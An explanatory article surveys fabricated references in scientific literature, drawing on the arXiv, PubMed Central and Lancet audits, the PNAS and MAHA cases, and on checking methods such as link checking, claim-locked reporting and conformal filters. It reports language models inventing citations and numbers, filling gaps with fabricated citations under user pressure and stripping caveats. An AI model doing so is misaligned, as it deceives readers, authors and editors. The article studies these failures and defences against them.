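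The fabricated references are also concentrated in fewer papers than chance would predict. The PubMed Central papers cite 51 works on average. At a rate of 0.27%, fabricated references that occurred independently would appear in about 13% of the papers, mostly one per paper, yet the lightly affected group grew by only 1.4 percentage points. Some fabricated references were in papers that already had an ordinary unmatched reference and so didn't enlarge the group, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

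Even so, invented references cluster far less than the fabricated results that Chen and colleagues found with FabScore. Affected papers from most sources had 14 to 34 of those results each. One faulty script can fill a table with false numbers. Zhao and colleagues think references go wrong separately, when authors accept some of a model's suggestions without checking them. In the experiments they cite from 2023 to 2025, models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated. Even at the lowest rate, an author who accepts three suggestions has about a 49% chance of including an invented reference (1 − 0.8³).

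Fabricated references are more common in papers by less experienced authors. On arXiv, affected papers had last authors with 62% fewer earlier publications than those of comparable papers. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27%. Small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references than large ones.

### What moderators and journals let through

Moderators at arXiv use software to help screen submissions. Zhao and colleagues analysed 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. But most submissions are accepted, and the researchers estimate that 78.8% of the invented references passed moderation. The other 21% were in rejected manuscripts, which contained only about 6% of all submitted references if the ratio of 4.5 was typical.

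The moderators don't audit reference lists, so the 78.8% doesn't measure how well they would catch invented references if they checked for them. They apparently rejected these manuscripts for other faults that tend to accompany such references.

Peer review removed few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found the PubMed Central versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The sample includes only papers that were eventually published, not those that journals rejected for good after a reviewer noticed a fabricated reference, so journals as a whole may stop more than 15% of fabricated references.

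A journal's reputation is a limited guide to whether the references in its papers are real. Zhao and colleagues sorted the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by scientific impact. The rate of invented references was markedly lower in the top group and markedly higher in the bottom group, but it showed no clear trend across the eight groups in between.

### The audit in *The Lancet*

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues looked for individual fabricated references. They published the results in May 2026 as a letter to *The Lancet*, *Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers*. The University of Eastern Finland, where one of them works, described the audit as AI-assisted in a press release.

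Topaz and colleagues screened 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection from January 2023 to February 2026. These papers contain about 125 million references, of which the team could verify 97.1 million. *谁的锅？*, an article by 李 and 梅 (2026) about retractions over false references, reports that the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives the number of fabricated references as 4,406, apparently with two digits swapped.

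The share of checked references that were sound, in the sense that the audit didn't identify them as fabricated, is

1 − 4,046/97,100,000 = 99.996%

About one reference in 24,000 was fabricated, and over the whole period one paper in 890 had at least one fabricated reference. That rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Review articles had a 57% higher rate than other papers.

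Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. That means the other 9% contained between 19% and 37% of all the fabrications. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated, even though the overall rate of sound references was 99.996%.

Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms had been the hardest problem, because even a tiny error rate produces many of them across 97 million references. The team checked the references in several stages, one of which was screening by a language model, and had independent reviewers validate the results. He put the system's accuracy at 91%. This must refer to the references it flagged, because errors on 9% of all references would have meant millions of false alarms.

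If the team didn't remove the false alarms from the published total, about 360 of the 4,046 references were real. The number of missed fabrications is unknown because, as Practical Neurology points out, the validation measured precision but not recall. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated the method on 500 records but that many details of it were missing.

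At the time of the audit, publishers had corrected or retracted only about 45 of the affected papers and had done neither for the other 98.4%. The figure makes publishers look somewhat more negligent than they were, because retractions are slow and, if PubMed Central added papers at a steady pace, about three quarters of the affected papers had appeared since the start of 2025. But without systematic checks, most publishers probably didn't know there was anything to correct.

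### Why the figures for PubMed Central differ

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues found half as many in more than three years. The size of the collections can't explain the difference, since both cover between 50,000 and 70,000 papers a month, with about 50 references each.

Part of the difference is a matter of timing. Topaz and colleagues averaged over a period that began when inventions were still rare. The figures for 2025 below assume that the affected papers of that year had as many fabrications each as those of the whole period:

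| Measure | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of references, August 2025 against the whole audit | 0.27% | 0.0042% | 65 |
| Share of references, August 2025 against all of 2025 | 0.27% | about 0.008% | 33 |
| Share of papers affected | about 2% or more | 0.22% in 2025 | at least 9 |

Comparing similar periods lowers the ratio from 65 to about 33. The gap is narrower for papers than for references because each paper counts once, no matter how many fabricated references it contains.

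Most of the remaining difference probably comes from which references each study checked. Topaz and colleagues left out every reference without a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each paper it lists. An invented paper has no such number, so it could enter the audit only if a person or a program had attached a real paper's number to it. One commenter on Retraction Watch's article suspects that publishers' matching software often does this. Zhao and colleagues looked for titles that matched no known paper, whether or not the reference had an identifier.

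The excluded references make up about 22% of the total. They would account for the remaining gap if 1.2% of them were invented. That is plausible, because invented references should be more likely than real ones to lack an identifier.

The two teams also had different standards of proof. Topaz and colleagues had to be confident that each case was a fabrication, so they probably left out doubtful ones. Zhao and colleagues measured the excess over a baseline without judging individual references, so any drift in the baseline would be counted as fabrication. Such drift could explain the whole gap between the two estimates only if almost all of the 0.27-point excess were references to real works, which is hard to reconcile with the link to AI-assisted writing.

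Manually checking 1,000 randomly chosen references that lack identifiers could settle the matter. About twelve should be invented if coverage explains the gap, but hardly any if the baseline is at fault. Until then, 4,046 is best read as the number of cases that Topaz and colleagues could identify, and Zhao and colleagues' figure as a rougher but more complete estimate of how many exist.

### A retracted commentary in *PNAS*

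On 29 September 2025, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) published a commentary by two Israeli researchers on immune tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain. The journal retracted it on 6 July 2026. According to 李 and 梅, the editors had noticed references they couldn't verify. The Israeli researchers explained that they had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn the cited papers' PubMed identifiers into formatted references, and hadn't checked those references before submitting the commentary.

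The commentary had a dozen or so references, and most of them don't appear in public databases, so at least six must have been fabricated. The journal also objected to the first figure, which was made with AI against the journal's rules.

A PubMed identifier is a number that doesn't indicate a paper's title or author. Anyone who types it into PubMed gets the correct record. A language model that doesn't look it up can only produce a reference that resembles others on the subject.

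If the authors' account is right, every invented reference corresponded to a real paper that may well have supported what they wrote. A grader who judged only the commentary's statements might have found nothing wrong, but readers had no way to trace the evidence.

### The MAHA report

In May 2025, the US government's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. It had 522 footnotes, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*. A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reported that some of the cited studies didn't exist, according to their listed authors. BioSpace's *Fake Citations Plague RFK Jr.’s MAHA Report* counts at least seven untraceable sources.

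Seven of the MAHA report's 522 footnotes cite nonexistent sources, so 98.7% of its references exist if the others are real. The seven mattered more to the report's argument than their 1.3% share suggests. WORLD's *MAHA report cites nonexistent sources, news outlet says* reports that two of them supported a single claim, that a rise in drug advertising to the public had led to more prescriptions of antidepressants and ADHD drugs for children.

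According to WORLD, NOTUS found that the report also misstated the conclusions or parameters of several real studies. Searching for the studies' titles wouldn't reveal these errors. Harold Farber, a specialist in children's lung disease, denied writing a study credited to him in the report, and objected to the report's use of research on the overprescribing of asthma medication. In Fortune's *RFK Jr.’s ‘MAHA report’ revealed to have cited studies that don’t exist* (2025), he calls it "a tremendous leap of faith" to draw conclusions about national care in 2025 from one insurance programme in Texas between 2011 and 2015.

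The White House press secretary said that the report had "formatting issues" that didn't negate its substance, and that the government would update it. Formatting can produce invented references, as the *PNAS* case shows, but that would excuse the report only if each invented reference had replaced a real source that supported the same claim.

These errors look like the work of a language model, but they don't prove that one wrote the references. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, told PolitiFact that without clear disclosure or verification, readers can't know whether such information is based on real evidence.

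### Retraction or correction

Editors disagree about how to handle invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* audit that journals should retract any paper that contains an invented reference. They wrote that authors are responsible for everything in a paper and that retractions might lead others to check their references more carefully.

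David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that whether to retract a paper depends on how the fabricated reference supports the results. Topaz agrees, and thinks retraction is right when fabricated references are central to a paper's conclusions, while a correction may be more proportionate for one or two incidental ones. He believes many of these are honest mistakes by authors who didn't check an AI tool's output. The publisher PLOS doesn't automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct either, because misconduct involves intent.

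The share of invented references varies enormously between documents:

| Document | Invented references | All references | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on bowel surgery from Springer Nature | 12 | 14 | 86% |
| Paper that Topaz gave as an example | 18 | 30 | 60% |
| *PNAS* commentary | most | a dozen or so | over half |
| MAHA report | at least 7 | 522 | at least 1.3% |

Retraction is hard to argue against when most of a paper's references are invented. For other papers, Resnik's test is better than counting the fabricated references, as the two advertising studies in the MAHA report show. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics at Northwestern University, criticised the *Lancet* audit as "simplistic" because it didn't separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from those that are less important.

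Yet Bauchner and Rivara have a point, because an invented reference casts doubt on the others. Authors who cite a paper that doesn't exist can't have read it, and they may not have read the real ones either. Zhao and colleagues found that the valid references in affected papers favour prominent authors, just as the invented ones do, which suggests that a model chose some of the valid ones too. An editor who finds even one invented reference should therefore check whether the remaining sources support the text before settling for a correction.

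### Why the inventions looked sound

General-purpose chatbots often write references without looking anything up. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, explains that the chatbots put together plausible references from patterns in their training data. The parts of a fabricated reference may therefore be real.

One of the MAHA report's invented references was to a study of anxiety in adolescents, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* with the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as lead author. Keyes has done research on that subject and the journal exists, so a specialist skimming the footnotes would have had no reason to question the reference. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a similar pattern in an editorial for a higher education journal. At least nine of its 31 references were nonexistent or had the wrong journal or authors, and some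 credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written.

Nature (2026) reports that the researcher Guillaume Cabanac came across an invented reference to his own work. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it gave *Nature* as the journal. The reference's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles, didn't lead to the preprint.

Famous names are especially common in fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found that the researchers named in invented references, when they could be linked to real people, had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. Well-known names make a reference look trustworthy, and they also appear most often in a model's training data.

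Some fabricated references are less convincing. The commenter on Retraction Watch's article searched reference lists for works with both a "J. Doe" and a "J. Smith" among their authors, and reported more than 300 suspicious articles. Spotting such references requires no knowledge of the subject, so many authors and reviewers seem not to read reference lists at all. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they paste in formatted references without checking them.

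Checking references doesn't always catch a fabricated one. Topaz told 林 that he began his audit after a chatbot inserted an invented reference into a commentary he was polishing. He knew about the problem and had checked the references himself through several rounds of revision, but he missed the invented one until the journal's editor questioned it.

Fabricated references are also becoming harder to detect. Google Scholar lists cited works even when it has no copy of them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that they couldn't match to any publication. An author who searches for one of these titles will find it listed, apparently with a citation.

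## Methods that check or guarantee every claim

Developers can check references before a text reaches readers, restrict what a model writes, or delete the claims most likely to be false.

### Checking every link

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that language models cite. They tested ten models on 100 research questions and three newer models on questions from experts in 32 fields.

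The software requests each page and, if it doesn't load, looks up its address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the software counts the address as stale, because the page once existed. Otherwise, it counts the address as invented.

Between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses each of the ten models cited counted as invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate and cited 113 addresses per question, so its average report contained about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's deep research agent cited 41 per question, of which one or two counted as invented. Every dead address cited by four other OpenAI models lacked an archived copy, which suggests that the models made these addresses up instead of copying them from search results.

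Some of the rates that Rao and colleagues call lower bounds may be too high, because a real page counts as invented if it has gone offline and the archive never saved it.

They then let three models answer 435 questions using the checking tool, urlhealth, and replace any address that failed. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool helped less with GPT-5 nano, a smaller model that kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected. About 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were dead.

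These figures leave out the 10% to 20% of addresses that the tool couldn't classify, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and blocks on automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 such addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share is typical, another 1% to 2% of all addresses were dead, which is more than the tool had confirmed.

The checked answers also cited fewer sources. GPT-5.1 cited 46 web addresses per question without the tool and 11 with it, although other differences between the two experiments may explain part of the drop.

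### What a link check misses

A working link shows only that a page exists. *ReportBench* (2025), a test of research agents, describes a report that linked to a real paper and summarised it correctly but credited it to a "Kulkarni", who didn't write it. A link check would also pass an invented finding attributed to a real paper, and it can't test claims without citations. In a 2023 audit of AI search engines, cited by Rao and colleagues, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

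A person therefore still has to open each source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, checking the numbers, the group studied, the direction of the effect and the strength of the wording. If an article reports its own results, they also have to trace these to the data and code. Kosmos makes this easier by linking each statement to code or a paper, but someone must still judge whether the statement follows from it.

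### The cost of checking everything

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, recorded how long it takes people to check claims. They collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three annotators judged each claim, using up to ten web pages that software had found for them. The work took 294 hours in total. Each claim took about nine minutes, or three per annotator, and cost about $7.50.

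Many of these claims are simple, such as whether it costs money to call an ambulance in Japan. Scientific claims take longer to check. The doctoral students who checked research reports for Huang and colleagues took about 39 minutes per statement on average.

| | One reader, 3 minutes per claim | Three readers, 9 minutes per claim | Research reports, 39 minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article with 50 claims | 2.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 32 hours |
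| 100 such articles | 250 hours | 750 hours | 3,200 hours |

At $7.50 per claim, checking the 100 articles would cost $37,500. At three minutes per claim, checking the estimated 300 million claims in Grokipedia once would take 15 million hours, or a year's work for about 7,500 people.

Checking every claim wouldn't catch every error. Niwa and colleagues' annotators couldn't settle 29% of the claims from the pages they had. Huang and colleagues hid test claims with known answers among the statements they gave to the doctoral students. The students judged only 60.8% of these test claims correctly, even though they were working in their own fields. Four in five of the test claims were false, so the students must have accepted at least about a quarter of the false ones.

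The students did much better as auditors. When an AI system disagreed with the current verdict on a claim, they compared the evidence for each side and chose between the two. After four rounds, 90.9% of the verdicts on the hidden claims were correct. This suggests that software should look for evidence and people should judge it.

### Fixing the claims before the prose

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, propose claim-locked reporting, which settles what a report may state before a language model writes any of it:

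1. A statistical analysis produces the results and saves them in a structured file.
2. Software turns the results into a ledger of claims. Each entry gives the claim's source, its numbers, the direction of the effect and the strongest wording allowed.
3. Fixed rules look for known risks, such as a result that disappears after an adjustment. They can weaken a claim's wording or block the claim, but they can't strengthen it.
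4. Software prints the numbers, tables and directions from the ledger.
5. The language model writes only the sentences that connect them.

In one example, Fan and colleagues compared brain scans of obese and normal-weight people. They found 10,041 connections between brain regions that differed between the groups, but only eight after adjusting for body mass index. A model writing freely could correctly report the 10,041 but omit the adjusted result. The ledger keeps both numbers in one claim and bans the phrase "independent obesity effect".

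Fan and colleagues also tested the method on results from 200 clinical trials. For each method, two language models each wrote two reports on every trial, giving 800 reports. The researchers inspected the numbers that software couldn't match to the trial's record, and counted a number as a harmful fabrication if it was a statistical result missing from that record. In a smaller test, a reviewer checked whether each report reversed the direction of the effect, without knowing which method had produced the report.

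| Method | Harmful fabrications | Reports that reversed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form text | 47 of 800 (5.9%) | 14 of 117 (12.0%) |
| Template that the model fills in | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 17 of 119 (14.3%) |
| Claim-locked reporting | 0 of 800 | 0 of 116 |

Finding no fabrications in 800 reports implies a rate below about 0.4% by the rule of three. But the reports cover only 200 trials, so 1.5% is a safer limit if errors cluster by trial. The software also accepted any number within 5% of a recorded one, which could have hidden some misreported values. The reports had no reversed effects largely because the ledger copies the direction from the trial's record.

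Using FActScore to choose between the methods would have led to the wrong one. On 30 of the trials, claim-locked reports scored 0.55 and free-form reports scored 0.84. One free-form report reversed a trial's result but got a perfect score because its numbers appeared in the source. A claim-locked report that correctly described an increase from 2.77 to 5.76 scored zero.

Claim-locking limits a report to the kinds of claims its developers planned for. The ledger cannot include an unexpected pattern or a new interpretation. The clinical test also left out trials that found no significant difference, which would need their own wording rules.

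The connecting sentences can still contain unsupported material. In excerpts from the brain-scan reports, reviewers found an average of 0.53 unsupported items per claim-locked report, compared with 1.65 in free-form text. The 0% rate of harmful fabrication therefore applies only to statistical results.

Claim-locking also can't detect fabrication in the results file. A claim-locked report would still print a made-up number from a script, such as the 85.5% success rate in one of FabScore's papers. The method is therefore best suited to analyses that someone has already checked.

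### Telling a model to leave gaps

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system that relies on instructions to the model and approval by the human author. The model may use only evidence that the author has approved and must leave a marked placeholder where evidence is missing. The author must approve the work at eight points, from its scope to the final manuscript. The experiments tested a shortened version of the instructions, without the human approvals.

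In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 received small, made-up datasets and had to write a results section with five findings. Two of the five required something that wasn't in the data, such as a p-value or a running time.

| Response to a request for a missing result | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a number, without the rules | 60 of 60 (100%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Invented a number, with the rules | 16 of 60 (27%) | 0 of 30 |
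| Left a placeholder, without the rules | 0 of 60 | 0 of 30 |
| Left a placeholder, with the rules | 44 of 60 (73%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |

The rules clearly helped, but with only 30 cases, GPT-5.2's true fabrication rate with the rules could still be as high as about 10%.

A second experiment tested citations by giving the models four real papers and requiring them to cover six topics, with at least one citation for each. The papers covered only four of the topics. Without the rules, GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 citations. GPT-4o-mini fabricated none, but it wrote about the two unsupported topics without citing anything, so a reference checker would have passed its text. With the rules, the models fabricated none of 168 citations and marked 88 of the 90 cases where a topic had no supporting paper.

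Instructions can fail when users push against them. When a user insisted that the editor wouldn't accept placeholders, GPT-4o-mini filled 72% of the gaps with fabricated or unapproved citations, and GPT-5.2 filled 8%. Jha and colleagues also asked the models to make cautious paragraphs more compelling. Every revision made without the rules removed a caveat or added a superlative or an unsupported number, as did about 60% of those made with the rules. Newer models may follow such rules more reliably, as GPT-5.2 did, but claim-locking is safer for numbers because software prints them regardless of what the model does.

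The rules can also exclude useful literature. Without them, GPT-5.2 cited 41 real papers from outside the approved set, some of which might have been relevant. A misreading of an approved paper would still pass, because the scoring checked only which papers the models cited, not what they wrote about them. Fabricated data would also pass if the author supplied it.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a way to filter a text after a model has written it. The developer chooses an error level *α*, such as 10%, and the filter deletes enough claims for at least 90% of articles to contain no false ones. Unlike claim-level accuracy, this target is a share of whole articles. The method has five steps:

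1. Collect *n* calibration articles of the same kind as those to be published, split them into claims and have people grade every claim.
2. Use software to give each claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how many answers contained the claim.
3. For each calibration article, note the highest score of any false claim. Deleting every claim up to that score would remove all the false ones.
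4. Sort these *n* values from lowest to highest. The threshold is the *k*th smallest, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
5. In each new article, delete every claim that scores no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration articles and an error level of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value.

The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If a new article comes from the same source as the 99 graded ones, the highest score among its false claims is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with theirs. In 90 of those places, that score is no higher than the threshold, so the filter removes every false claim. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the filter then removes more true claims.

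Calibration takes a lot of labor because people have to grade every claim. Grading 99 articles with 50 claims each takes about 250 hours at three minutes per claim, or about 3,200 hours at the pace of Huang and colleagues' students. An error level of 1% requires at least 99 articles, and 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer articles, *k* is larger than *n* and the filter has to delete everything.

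### What the filter removes

In Mohri and Hashimoto's test on biographies written by GPT-4, filtering out roughly half of the claims raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about a quarter to about 80%. The filter removed all of one biography, about a Colombian high jumper, and the output was a suggestion to try a search engine.

An empty article contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which searched for evidence before answering. Their published rates imply the following results for 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches:

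| Target share of answers without unsupported claims | Empty answers | Answers with only supported claims | Answers with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| 80% | 21 | 62 | 17 |
| 90% | 49 | 43 | 8 |
| 95% | 83 | 15 | 2 |

At the 95% target, 98 of the 100 answers counted as successes, but 83 of those were empty. Of the answers with content, only 89% were fully supported. The filter greatly reduced the number of bad answers, but it also removed most of the good ones. The 80% target seems the better choice here, since it halved the number of bad answers and removed only three good ones.

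The loss was smaller on two other sets of questions, where 36% and 51% of the model's answers kept some content at the 95% target. Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested older models in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and found that 4% to 31% of claims remained at that target.

In both studies, the model that wrote the answers also labeled their claims as supported or unsupported. The guarantee therefore applies to the model's labels, and a fabrication that the model mislabels counts as supported. The confidence scores measured how closely a claim resembled the retrieved passages, so a claim with one altered number may score almost as high as the correct version.

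The filter can fail when fabrications are convincing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, replaced some true claims in their test texts with plausible false ones. The share of filtered texts without errors fell sharply, often to well below the target. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration data raised the share again but left far more texts empty. The filter could also miss its target when a different model had written the calibration texts, especially in mathematics. A developer would therefore need new calibration texts whenever the model or the subject changes.

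Deleting claims can also make a text misleading. If the filter kept the claim that 10,041 brain connections differed but deleted the claim that only eight still differed after adjustment, every claim left would be true, but the reader would draw the wrong conclusion.

### A guarantee on average

The conformal guarantee is itself an average over articles. Suppose that 90 of 100 articles are about well-studied genes and ten are about obscure ones. If the filter removes every false claim from the 90, it meets its 90% target even if all ten articles about obscure genes still contain false claims. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many false claims remain in an article that fails.

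Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration articles. A developer normally calibrates once and keeps the threshold. With 99 calibration articles, the share of clean articles has a standard deviation of about three percentage points across calibration sets, so an unlucky developer could unknowingly use a threshold that yields only around 85% clean articles.

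Later methods are meant to give more specific guarantees. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for subgroups of prompts, such as those on one topic. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the threshold to each prompt. It uses one part of the graded data to predict how strict the filter needs to be and another part to calibrate the adjusted scores. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts conformal prediction to chains of reasoning, in which one claim may depend on another that the filter has deleted.

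A guarantee specific to articles about obscure genes would prevent the failure in the example, if the developer had enough graded articles about such genes. But it would still be a success rate across similar articles. If that rate were 90%, a reader of one article couldn't tell whether it was among the 10% that contain a false claim.
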